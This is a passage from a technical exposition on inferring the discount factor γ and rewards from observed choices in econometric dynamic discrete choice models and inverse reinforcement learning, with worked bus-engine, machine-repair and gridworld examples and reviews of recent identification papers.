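Merging states can also leave γ with no effect on the predicted choices. In the two-state bus example, the manager replaces an engine because a low-mileage bus is worth more next period. If the analyst merges low and high mileage, running the bus and replacing the engine lead to the same state, so the continuation value cancels when the two actions are compared. Replacement then looks like an expense with no later benefit.

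The inferred γ also depends on whether the analyst attaches rewards to states, r(s), or to pairs of states and actions, r(s,a). Many IRL models use r(s). Every action in a state then brings the same immediate reward, so an agent with γ = 0 is indifferent between them and chooses at random. Any regular pattern in the choices therefore requires γ to be above 0, but this requirement comes from the form of the reward rather than from the data. With r(s,a), γ = 0 can fit any noisy policy, as the static twin in the previous section does.

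The two forms may also differ in whether a reward arrives when the agent takes an action or one step later, when it reaches the next state. The agent with γ = 0.9 will appear to have γ = 0.92 if the analyst counts the five-step delay as six steps, and 0.88 if the analyst counts it as four. Delaying both rewards by one step is less serious because it multiplies the difference in value by γ, which has the same effect as a change in σ.

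### Constraints that the record leaves out

Suppose the later reward of 10 goes only to agents with a ticket, and half the agents have one. Each agent knows whether it has a ticket, but the analyst does not. All the agents have γ = 0.95 and σ = 1. Those with a ticket wait 98% of the time and those without wait 2% of the time, so the analyst sees waiting in about half of all cases. An analyst who believes the later reward is available to everyone will estimate γ at about 0.83.

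Checking how often waiting leads to the reward does not help. People without a ticket gain nothing by waiting, so they rarely wait. Almost everyone who does wait has a ticket, and about 98% of the waits in the record end with the reward.

Tran and colleagues give a real-life example in which an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, transport that the person cannot use, or activities missing from the data. The same omission can affect the estimate of γ. If a parent turns down a training course because they have to be at home every afternoon, the data will show only that they gave up higher future earnings. The analyst could wrongly attribute this to impatience or to a taste for being at home.

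The remedy is to treat the constraint as a limit on the available actions rather than as part of the reward. This requires data on the constraint, such as the children's ages and school hours. It would also help to observe the same parents after the constraint is lifted, for example when a nursery opens nearby. Those who were patient all along should then start taking the course.

### Mistaken beliefs and unfinished learning

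Analysts usually assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, which lets them estimate its beliefs by counting observed transitions. Rawat and Rust call this assumption, known as rational expectations, a strong one. An agent with γ = 0.95 that wrongly expects a ten-step wait instead of five values the later reward at 5.99. An analyst who uses the true delay will conclude that γ is 0.9025, which is 0.95 squared. An agent that underestimates the delay will look more patient than it is. Misjudged delays also make the evidence from animals harder to interpret.

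Beliefs can sometimes be inferred from behaviour, but only if something else is known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, which estimated how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues could reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they also restricted the form that the beliefs could take. In most settings the rewards are less obvious, but the analyst can still ask agents what they expect, or tell them the true delay and see whether their choices change. The apparent γ should change if the agent had a false belief about the delay, but not if it already knew the delay.

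An agent that is still learning has beliefs that change during the record. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 and σ = 1 already knows what the immediate reward is worth but starts out expecting nothing from the later one. Each time it tries waiting, it closes a quarter of the gap between its estimate and the true value of 10. An analyst who assumes that it knows the rewards will see its patience apparently grow:

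| Times the agent has tried waiting | Its estimate of the later reward | Apparent γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 7.63 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9.44 | 0.94 |
| Very many | 10 | 0.95 |

The agent's γ was 0.95 throughout. Comparing early choices with late ones would reveal the trend, but an analyst who pools all the choices will get some average of these figures.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can infer from such agents. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, they can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how large the rewards are, however long the record. If the agent follows the soft rule and its estimates converge to the true values quickly enough, the observer can recover the values of the actions from how often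 the agent chooses them, given a convention for the overall level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not try to estimate patience, since they assume γ = 1 throughout, but their negative result is still a problem for anyone who does. Knowing which action is best gives only a bound on γ, as at the jackpot fork. A more precise estimate requires the sizes of the rewards.

The main confounds, with their apparent effects and the observations that would separate them from discounting, are:

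| Confound | Apparent effect on γ | Separating observation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice noise (σ) | Up or down | Another delay, or the amount at which the agent waits half the time |
| Concave utility | Down | Choices between lotteries or bundles of dated payments |
| Unknown shape of the shocks | Any value may fit | The amount at which the agent waits half the time, if the shocks favour neither option |
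| Hidden cost per step | Down | The same delay with both rewards halved |
| Unmodelled chance of ending | Down | A later reward guaranteed even if the process ends |
| Wrong length of step | Up or down | Time stamps and options of different durations |
| Merged waiting states | Down | Whether time already waited predicts giving up |
| Omitted constraint | Often down | Data on the constraint, or choices after it is gone |
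| Mistaken belief about delay | Down if the agent expects too long a wait, up if too short | Choices after the agent learns the true delay |
| Unfinished learning | Down at first, then rising, if the agent starts by undervaluing the later reward | Early choices compared with late ones |

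## The case for using changes that affect only the future

Suppose a change affects an agent's later prospects but not today's reward. An agent with γ = 0 won't react, because it cares only about today's reward. An agent that cares about the future may choose differently today. Econometricians who think choices can reveal γ base their argument on this reaction. They call the assumption that today's reward stayed the same an exclusion restriction, because it excludes some variable from the reward.

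Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, give the intuition that an agent who does not respond to a variable that affects only the future is probably myopic, and that the stronger the response, the more farsighted the agent. Abbring and Daljord give an example from work by Rossi, in which drivers earn points on petrol and can exchange them for a gift once they reach a threshold. Petrol is as useful to a driver with few points as to one with many, so if purchases speed up near the threshold, the gift must be the reason.

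### One more step of delay

Changing only the delay can rule out some accounts of an agent's choice without determining γ. Three accounts explained why the agent waits with probability 0.731, and lengthening the delay from one step to two separated them. The agent that likes waiting for its own sake still waits with probability 0.731, the patient one (γ = 0.9) with probability 0.525 and the impatient one (γ = 0.5) with probability 0.029. An observer who sees the rate fall to 0.525 can therefore rule out two of the accounts. But an agent with γ = 0.5 that values the immediate reward at 0.8 and the later one at 3.6 would also wait with probability 0.731 at the one-step delay and 0.525 at the two-step delay. The observer has two numbers and three unknowns (γ and the two rewards), so every γ strictly between 0 and 1 still fits.

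If the observer knows that the immediate reward is worth 8, the two delays are enough to identify the discount factor. Otherwise, the observer needs a third delay. At three steps, the agent with γ = 0.9 waits 33% of the time and the new one with γ = 0.5 waits 41%. As with the longer delays earlier, the discount factor is the ratio of successive falls in the log odds, which for the agent with γ = 0.9 is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9.

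So besides changing the agent's prospects, the observer has to measure how much the change is worth to the agent. An experimenter can do this by adding extra delays. Outside experiments, econometricians infer this value from the agent's choices in later states.

### Deriving the equation

Abbring and Daljord turn this into a single equation for γ. As in the bus example, one anchor action, K, has a reward of zero in every state. The noise scale σ is 1, and the observer has enough data to know every choice probability and transition probability.

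1. As before, the anchor's probability links its value to the value of the state: V(s) = Q(s,K) + m(s), where m(s) = −log π(K|s). The observer can compute m(s) by counting.
2. The anchor's reward is zero, so Q(s,K) is just γ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this again and again gives V(s) = m(s) + γE[m(s₁)] + γ²E[m(s₂)] + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent would pass through if it kept taking the anchor. (It need not ever do so. The path is only a way of adding up.) The observer now knows everything in V except γ.
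3. For any other action k, the log odds of k against the anchor are r(s,k) + γD(s). Here D(s) is the expected value of the next state after k minus its expected value after K, or how much k improves the agent's prospects.
4. Now take two states, x₁ and x₂, in which k brings the same reward today. Subtracting one set of log odds from the other cancels the reward:

log odds at x₁ − log odds at x₂ = γ [D(x₁) − D(x₂)]

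The left side is the observed change in behaviour, and the right side is γ times the change in incentives. Econometricians call this kind of equation a moment condition. It contains no rewards, and σ cancels because a different σ would multiply both sides by the same amount. That removes one of the main confounds in laboratory estimates, although the observer still has to assume the shape of the noise.

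Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction in 2002. Their "current value" is the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes k now and the anchor next, then chooses optimally. In the second, it takes the anchor both times, then chooses optimally. If this difference is the same in two states, the observer can replace V in the equation with m, which does not depend on γ. The right side is then γ times a known number, so at most one γ solves the equation if that number is not zero.

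It is hard to know when the assumption holds. The current value includes what the agent expects to gain later, which is part of what the observer is trying to infer. It is much easier to argue that petrol is equally useful at two points balances than that these two odd plans differ in value by the same amount at both. Abbring and Daljord report that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it covered restrictions on today's reward. It doesn't, and such a restriction can leave more than one γ possible.

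### When two discount factors fit

Abbring and Daljord's first example has three states and two actions, the anchor and one alternative. The agent takes the alternative 50% of the time in the first state, 49% in the second and 10% in the third. The exclusion restriction is that the alternative brings the same reward in the first two states, so only differences in prospects can explain the gap between 50% and 49%, which is 0.040 in log odds.

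The transitions are as follows:

| Current state and action | Next: first | Next: second | Next: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, alternative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second, alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First, anchor | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second, anchor | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Third, anchor | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Putting these numbers into the moment condition gives:

| γ | Difference in incentives | Predicted difference in log odds |
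|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.098 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit exactly. The agent with γ = 0.34 gives the future less weight but sees a larger difference in prospects between the two states. The difference is smaller at γ = 0.95 because the anchor usually keeps the agent where it is, so any advantage of the first state over the second lasts for many steps. A farsighted agent counts more of those steps, which makes it more reluctant to leave the first state by taking the alternative.

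The two solutions also imply different rewards. In the first two states, the alternative's reward is higher than the anchor's by about 0.08 if γ = 0.34 and by about 0.28 if γ = 0.95. Applying Magnac and Thesmar's restriction to the same data gives a single solution, γ = 0.31.

The predicted response rises with γ up to about 0.75 and then falls, so a weak response can come from either a myopic agent or a very patient one. Even a response of zero may not prove myopia, because the differences in prospects might cancel out for some γ above 0.

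### How many answers there can be

Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 1 shows that an exclusion restriction still narrows the identified set to isolated points, provided that the agent responds to the change or that the change would matter to an agent with γ just above 0. This is because the difference between the two sides of the moment condition is a power series in γ. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros cannot accumulate at any point below 1. So only finitely many solutions can lie below, say, 0.99, and a computer can find them by searching over that range of γ.

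*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that a model with J states has at most J − 1 solutions. The example above reaches this limit, with three states and two solutions.

In some problems, the agent's current choice has no effect on its later state if it takes the anchor for the next ρ periods. Econometricians call this *finite dependence*, and Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 2 shows that there are then at most ρ solutions. For example, replacing a bus engine resets the mileage whatever the manager did before, so ρ = 1 and there is at most one solution.

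Suppose a bus has three levels of mileage. Running it takes it from low to middle, then to high, where it stays, and replacing the engine returns it to low. The manager replaces 10% of engines at low mileage, 20% at middle and 50% at high, and running the bus brings the same reward at low and middle mileage. The log odds of running it are 2.197 at low mileage and 1.386 at middle. Since the rewards are the same, the difference of 0.811 arises only because running the bus leads to middle mileage in the first case and high mileage in the second, so it equals γ times the difference in value between those two levels. A bus at middle mileage is worth log(0.5/0.2), or 0.916, more than one at high mileage, whatever γ is. So γ must be 0.811/0.916, or about 0.885.

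Decisions that end the problem, such as closing a firm for good, work in the same way. Cases where firms can re-enter a market are more complicated. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe market entry and exit as a case with two possible values of γ, while the version that Abbring and Daljord analyse has no exit costs and gives only one value. If entry is also free, the choices carry no information about γ, because a firm only has to consider whether it would make money this period.

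The data can also identify a single value of γ without finite dependence. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, women gain experience by working and may lose it when they do not work. Work is equally rewarding for novices and for those still learning, but the learners are closer to the higher pay of experienced workers. Novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%. In this example, a higher γ always predicts a larger gap between these rates, so only the true value, 0.80, fits. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction fails on these data because it would require a γ of about 2.

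Where one restriction leaves several values, a second may choose between them. In one example, the first restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90, the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, and the true value is the one they share. This works less well with real samples. When Abbring and Daljord changed the choice probabilities by less than the second decimal place, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The closest match was now among the low values. Their recommended method reports a set instead, in this case everything from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. That is an honest answer, but it leaves open whether the agent is patient. (Related restrictions can help to detect present bias, an extra reduction in the weight of everything that is not immediate, as Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic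 Discrete Choice Models*, show.)

### Using the calendar

Time can be the variable that changes only the future. If the agent's tastes stay the same, a known final date helps because choices in the last period reveal the rewards. Choices one period earlier then reflect those rewards plus γ times a known continuation value. Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 3 also covers comparisons between earlier dates, but it allows more solutions the further the earlier of the two dates is from the end.

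This requires data on the final period, and many records stop before it. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that the observer doesn't need that data. Rewards and transition probabilities must stay constant during the record, but anything can happen afterwards.

In their smallest example, a firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine, which is either in good condition or worn. Left alone, a good machine is worn at the next date with probability 0.25, and a worn one with probability 0.75. Repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20. The firm repairs more often as time goes on:

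| Date | Repairs a good machine | Repairs a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Let vₜ be the value of a worn machine at date t minus the value of a good one.

1. For a good machine, the log odds of repair change by −0.1057 between dates 1 and 2 (earlier minus later). The reward for repair has not changed, so this must equal −0.20γ(v₂ − v₃). The change between dates 2 and 3, −0.3051, equals −0.20γ(v₃ − v₄) for the same reason. With only the first of these equations, any γ would fit, because the observer could adjust v₂ − v₃ to match.
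2. The Bellman equation links the two changes in value. It gives v₂ − v₃ = −0.1021 + 0.5γ(v₃ − v₄). The first number comes from the choice probabilities, through the same m(s) as before, with leaving the machine alone as the anchor. The 0.5 is 0.75 − 0.25, the extra chance that an unrepaired machine will be worn next time if it is worn now.
3. Multiplying this equation by −0.20γ turns both changes in value into the observed changes in log odds, so −0.1057 = γ[0.0204 + 0.5 × (−0.3051)], or −0.1057 = −0.1321γ.

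The solution is γ = 0.80, the value that Liu and Lin used to generate the probabilities. The worn machine gives the same answer. The unknown v₄ has dropped out, so the observer doesn't need to know what the machine is worth when the record ends.

With more than two states, the method can require more dates, and the equation may contain γ² and higher powers. In three simulated designs with four states each, Liu and Lin needed three, four and five dates. With one date fewer in each design, every γ between 0 and 1 fitted. If the agent's choices never change over time, every γ in that range fits no matter how many dates are used.

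All of this assumes exact probabilities. Liu and Lin also measured the estimates' error in finite samples, where each sample path records seven decisions. The table gives the root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of an error, for the design that needs five dates. The true γ was 0.8 and the transition probabilities were known. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the choices reveal about γ.

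| Sample paths | Low: Liu and Lin | Low: maximum likelihood | High: Liu and Lin | High: maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.282 | 0.149 |
| 100,000 | 0.364 | 0.260 | 0.136 | 0.121 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Ignoring the data and always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.3. In the less informative case, Liu and Lin's method did worse than that even with 100,000 paths, and maximum likelihood did only slightly better. With 10,000 paths, the typical 95% confidence set covered the whole range searched, from 0.02 to 0.98. With a million paths, its length was still 0.74. An econometrician may therefore be able to prove that the data determine γ and still learn almost nothing about it from a data set of realistic size.

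### Restricting the form of the reward

Some researchers assume a formula for the reward instead of an exclusion restriction. Komarova and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as mileage, with unknown weights. If the formula has fewer weights than there are rewards to explain, the surplus equations can determine γ. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe this as more or less the complement of Abbring and Daljord's approach, which requires an exclusion restriction but doesn't assume a form for the reward.

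How much the answer depends on the formula is easy to see with the three-level bus. The manager again replaces 10%, 20% and 50% of engines, and mileage is 0, 1 or 2:

| Assumption about the reward for running the bus | γ |
|---|---|
| The same at low and middle mileage | 0.885 |
| Falls with the square of mileage | 0.38 |
| Falls in a straight line with mileage | None fits |
| Never rises with mileage | Anything from 0 to 0.885 |

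The choices are identical in every row. An analyst who thinks costs grow with the square of mileage will conclude that this manager is very impatient, while one who thinks they stay flat at first will not. Many applied papers combine an exclusion restriction with a formula, so it is hard to tell which one produced the estimate. Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating γ from the moment condition first and the rewards afterwards, so that a mistake in the formula cannot affect γ.

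The last row is an example of a shape restriction, the approach Hao and colleagues favour. Economic theory rarely implies that a reward is linear, but it often implies that the reward rises with some variable, rises more and more slowly, or doubles when all prices double. Restrictions written as equations can narrow γ to a few possible values, while inequalities give ranges. In one simulated model of market entry with a true γ of 0.95, the inequalities alone narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972.

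Hao and colleagues also reduce the need for an anchor. In another simulated market, the observer knows the firm's operating profit but not what it would get for its assets if it left. The data determine γ even though they can't determine all the costs. This is an improvement because setting an unknown reward to zero was one of the more arbitrary steps in the standard method.

Their method is less precise on real data. Hao and colleagues applied it to satellite records of corn and soybean planting in one Iowa county, assuming only that planting corn two years running is more rewarding when market conditions favour it. For fields that followed corn with corn about 40% of the time, they estimated that γ was between 0.681 and 0.848 a year. Two other methods of sorting the fields into types gave only upper bounds, of 0.954 and 0.771. Removing a statistical correction to the estimated market transitions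 gave a range of 0.459 to 0.629, entirely below the original range. These ranges do not include sampling error either.

### What the data can refute

For about half the Iowa fields, which almost never grew corn twice in a row, no value of γ was consistent with the assumption. Hao and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong for those fields. Data can refute a model that makes this assumption, which is an advantage over the unrestricted model.

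The bus examples can fail in the same way. If the manager replaced 40% of engines at high mileage instead of 50%, equal rewards at low and middle mileage would require γ = 1.17. An analyst who insists on γ below 1 would have to drop the equal-rewards restriction. In the earlier two-level example, where running the bus leads to high mileage from either state, the two rewards for running it differ by 2.20 at every γ, so equal rewards cannot fit the data.

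But a false restriction may also fit the data perfectly. Suppose that running a bus at middle mileage is worth 0.35 less than at low mileage, perhaps because it uses more fuel. The replacement rates of 10%, 20% and 50% then come from a manager with γ = 0.50. An analyst who assumes equal rewards will still estimate γ as 0.885 and won't be able to detect the error from the data. Abbring and Daljord acknowledge that the analyst must then defend the restriction on other grounds. Here, a mechanic's records would help more than data on another thousand buses.

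The same goes for several other assumptions. Abbring and Daljord's equation still holds if the anchor's reward is an unknown constant, but not if it varies between states in unknown ways. The shape of the noise also has to be assumed, and as Norets and Tang showed, mistakes about it can be serious. Liu and Lin's method treats every change in behaviour over time as a result of changing prospects, so if a firm's repair costs gradually fell, the estimate of γ could be wrong.

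I think the exclusion restriction is still the best of these options for observational data. People who know the setting can dispute it because it is a claim about one comparison, whereas a formula is a claim about every state at once.

### Correct beliefs

All these methods assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. This assumption matters more for exclusion restrictions than for most of the other methods, because the observer interprets a change in behaviour as a response to changed prospects. If the agent hasn't noticed the change in its prospects, it won't respond, and the observer may mistake it for a myopic agent.

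Smaller errors in the firm's beliefs can also bias the estimate of γ. In the repair example, suppose the firm believes that an unrepaired worn machine stays worn with probability 0.85, when the true probability is 0.75. The 0.5 in the calculation should then be 0.6, and the firm's choices imply γ = 0.65. An analyst who uses the true probabilities will still find 0.80, with a perfect fit. If the firm instead believed the probability was 0.65, its choices would imply γ = 1.04, so no firm with γ below 1 could hold that belief and make these choices.

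Researchers can also study beliefs themselves. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe work on how McDonald's and Burger King expanded in Britain, in which Aguirregabiria and Magesan used an exclusion restriction to test whether each chain correctly predicted its rival's behavior. They found significant evidence that Burger King did not.

However, an observer cannot infer both γ and the agent's beliefs from one record alone. Liu and Lin solve for γ in their repair example by taking the beliefs as known. They point out that An, Hu and Xiao had already used the same two equations to solve for the beliefs, with γ known. An observer who knows neither needs outside information, which could come from asking the firm how likely it thinks a worn machine is to stay worn.

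## The case for comparing agents that share a goal

Observing a second agent can provide information that one agent's choices don't. If two agents want the same things and face the same situation but discount at different rates, the difference in their behaviour shows how much they expect to gain later. This works well for recovering the reward when the observer knows both discount factors, but recovering the discount factors too is much harder.

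### Two managers with known discount factors

In the two-level bus example, manager A has γ = 0.9 and replaces 10% of engines at low mileage and 50% at high mileage. Manager B has the same rewards but γ = 0.5, and replaces 6.0% and 36.7%. Suppose the observer knows both discount factors and that σ = 1, but none of the rewards. Let D be how much more a low-mileage bus is worth to a manager than a high-mileage one.

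1. At high mileage, the log odds of running the bus are 0 for A and 0.547 for B. For each manager, they equal today's advantage of running over replacing, minus γD. Today's advantage is the same for both, so subtracting gives 0.9D_A − 0.5D_B = 0.547.
2. As before, D is the logarithm of the ratio of the manager's two replacement rates (1.609 for A and 1.803 for B), but now plus any difference between the rewards for replacing at low and high mileage. That difference is also the same for both managers, so D_B − D_A = 0.194.
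3. The two equations give D_A = 1.61 and D_B = 1.80.

Running the bus therefore earns 3.65 more reward than replacing its engine at low mileage, and 1.45 more at high mileage. The solution also shows that replacement has the same reward at both levels, which was a necessary assumption in the earlier analysis of this example. All four rewards are now known except for a constant added to each of them.

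Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove the general result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They assume that both agents follow the soft rule and that the observer knows the transition probabilities, both discount factors and σ. If the two decision problems are different enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to a constant.

In a test on a random problem with ten states and five actions, fitting one policy, with γ = 0.95, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but gave the wrong reward. Adding a policy with γ = 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

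### The linear system behind the result

The proof uses the formula from the earlier construction, which gives an agent's reward in terms of its policy and its value function V. Two agents with the same reward must get the same answer from that formula. Setting their answers equal removes the reward:

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = σ log π₂(a|s) − σ log π₁(a|s)

The subscripts refer to the two agents, whose transition probabilities may also differ. Each action in each state gives one such equation. The observer knows the right side and every coefficient on the left, so the only unknowns are the values of each state, one for each agent. Solving for V₁ and putting it back into the formula gives the reward.

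*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether the problems are "different enough". With |S| states, the system has 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at most 2|S| − 1 equations can be independent. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the system, which is the number of independent equations, equals 2|S| − 1. The bus example passes the test because three of its four equations are independent.

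If the agents differ only in γ, the condition is simpler. The differences between the transition matrix for one reference action and those for the other actions, stacked together, must have rank |S| − 1. This means that a function of the state has the same expected next value under every action only if it is constant.

This condition fails when a variable that no action can influence, such as the weather, affects the agent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then stays ambiguous however many agents the observer watches, even if they live in different climates. Such variables are common in economics. In one standard model of company investment, productivity varies regardless of what the company does, and the system had a rank of 552 when it needed 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) solved the problem.

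An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the full reward. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that observing four agents, each facing a different wind distribution, was enough to predict the best policy under a new one, although the reward was still ambiguous. They also show that an observer who watches agents with two known discount factors in one environment can predict behaviour at any third if one action commutes with all the others. This means that the order in which the agent takes that action and any other doesn't affect where it ends up.

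These results assume exact probabilities. In the bus example, solving for D_A involves dividing by the difference between the discount factors. An error of 0.01 in the first equation changes D_A by 0.025 when those factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.90 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the system has to be well conditioned so that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the answer.

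### When the discount factors are unknown

An engineer can look up the γ of a program, but nobody can look up a person's. Without that knowledge, the two managers' choices fit many pairs of discount factors:

| γ for A | γ for B | Advantage of running, low mileage | Advantage of running, high mileage | Reward for replacing at low minus high mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 3.65 | 1.45 | 0 |
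| 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.56 | 1.36 | −0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.88 | 0.68 | −0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 | −0.90 | −3.41 |

Every row reproduces all four replacement rates, including the last, where B is the more patient manager. If the observer knows that replacement brings the same reward at both levels, A must be more patient than B, but many pairs of values still fit. Adding a third manager wouldn't determine the values, because each new manager adds one useful equation and one new unknown γ.

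Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study this problem in general. They describe their work as the first on agents with a shared reward and different horizons, as far as they knew, although Giwa and Lee (2021), in *A Marginal Log-Likelihood Approach for the Estimation of Discount Factors*, had already proposed a method for several experts. ("Expert" is the usual term in IRL for the agent under observation.)

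Yao and colleagues extend the rank test by guessing a γ for each expert and checking whether the equations have a solution. A wrong guess can leave no reward that fits, or exactly one, which may be wrong. They expect more experts to help because the number of equations grows faster than the number of unknowns. But many of the new equations may be redundant, as the bus example shows.

### How standard algorithms go wrong

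Yao and colleagues first tried to extend two existing algorithms to choose the discount factors as well as the reward, but both attempts failed for different reasons.

The first algorithm uses linear programming to apply Ng and Russell's largest-margin rule to all the experts at once. It maximises the sum of the experts' margins, minus a penalty for large rewards, while keeping every expert's policy optimal.

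Yao and colleagues' toy domain shows what can go wrong. An agent can go directly to a final state worth 10, or first pass through a state worth 6 or one worth 7. Attempts to take these routes succeed 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, and after a failure the agent stays where it is and can try again. A strictly maximising agent goes directly if γ is below about 0.43, through the state worth 6 if γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and through the state worth 7 if γ is higher. The observer sees one expert of each kind.

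The extended algorithm gave the three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and placed a reward only in the final state. With γ = 1 and no rewards along the way, all three routes are equally good because the agent always reaches the final state. The second and third experts are therefore optimal only because any route would be. The first expert, with γ = 0, considers only the next step, so the direct route wins by a margin of 9.5 if rewards are capped at 10. Under the true reward, the three margins add up to about 6 at most, so the algorithm gets a better score from a reward that explains only the first expert's behavior.

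Yao and colleagues fixed this by maximising the smallest margin instead of the total, counting only the places where the experts' actions can be strictly better. An outer search proposes a set of discount factors, and an inner search uses linear programming to find the best reward for that set. The score of that reward then guides the next proposal. On the toy domain, the search took fewer than 100 proposals, whereas a grid with steps of 0.01 has about a million combinations.

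The second algorithm uses maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This version multiplies the log probability of the choice at step t by γᵗ, which is harmless when γ is fixed but causes a problem when the algorithm can choose γ. Suppose an expert picks between two actions at random and the model predicts a 50–50 split. Each choice contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, before weighting, so the total is −6.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1.4 at γ = 0.5. The lower γ scores better only because it gives less weight to later choices. Even if the model predicted a 60–40 split at γ = 0.5, the score would still be about −1.4. The algorithm can therefore select parameters that do not reproduce the experts' policies. An ordinary likelihood, which counts every choice equally, would not have this fault.

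For noisy experts, Yao and colleagues instead maximise the entropy of the policies, subject to matching how often the experts visit each state, with visits discounted by γ. Their method also uses a two-level search. But the entropy is also a discounted total that grows with γ, so the method favours the highest discount factor that fits.

### What the experiments recovered

Yao and colleagues tested both new methods on the toy domain and two small grids, with three experts in each. In the "big-small" grid, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 in one corner and 20 in another, and loses 2 for each step. In the "cliff" grid, the agent risks a fall with a 10-point penalty on the way to a reward of 20.

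The rank test was also run on every combination of discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01. With three noisy experts, only the true combination passed in each domain. With two experts in the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors passed, and each pair had its own reward. For about 40% of these rewards, an agent that planned with the reward in new versions of the task lost more than half of the value it could have obtained.

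The result with three experts is weaker than it seems, because a coarse search can miss solutions between the grid points, and the toy domain has some. Suppose σ = 1 and the episode ends at the final state. The policies of experts with γ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 also fit discount factors of about 0.168, 0.388 and 0.883. With these discount factors, the rewards for the start, the two intermediate states and the final state are about 16.6, 5.7, −1.8 and 9.0, instead of 0, 6, 7 and 10. All three experts behave exactly as before, but the largest reward is now for staying at the start.

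So the search does not prove that three experts are enough, even in this domain. Yao and colleagues do not offer a general theorem either. A workshop version by Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, calls the result an "empirical characterization", and the full paper leaves to future work the question of when the reward can be recovered.

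The algorithms themselves recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. In the toy domain, the linear-programming method estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1. The middle estimate is outside the range of 0.43 to 0.88 in which that expert's route is best under the true reward. The entropy method gave these results:

| Domain | True γs | Estimated γs |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
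| Big-small | 0.10, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(The paper gives the first true value for big-small as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.) None of the estimates is below the true value. This is probably due to the method's preference for high discount factors, since in practice the method accepts policies that only approximately match the experts.

The methods recovered the rewards better than the discount factors. Agents that planned with the linear-programming method's reward in new versions of the tasks lost at most 4% of the available value on average. Agents using the entropy method's reward did about as well on the two grids but lost 21% in the toy domain, the same as with the faulty algorithm that had assigned two experts γ = 1. Knowing the order of the discount factors may therefore be enough to transfer a reward, but knowing how patient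 each expert is requires the values themselves.

### Whether the agents really share a goal

All of this depends on the agents having the same reward, because a difference in tastes can look exactly like a difference in patience. A manager with γ = 0.9 would also have Manager B's replacement rates of 6.0% and 36.7% if every new engine cost that manager 0.72 more than it costs A. An observer who assumes that the managers share a reward will mistake the extra cost for impatience.

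The data can sometimes refute the assumption. In the bus example, the log odds of running the bus are 2.20 higher at low mileage than at high mileage for both managers. If the managers share a reward, these gaps must be equal whatever their discount factors are. Comparing the gaps would detect a manager who particularly dislikes running worn buses, or one whose choices are noisier, since noise shrinks the gap. It can't detect a manager who pays more for every engine, because the higher price leaves the gap unchanged.

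The assumption that agents share a goal is doubtful in some proposed applications. Yao and colleagues suggest that doctors who take patients off ventilators aggressively have a smaller discount factor, because they prioritize immediate changes in the patient's condition. But those doctors may instead worry more about the harm ventilators do. Yao and colleagues also describe a health app whose users choose short-term, long-term or maintenance goals, and people who choose different goals may want different things.

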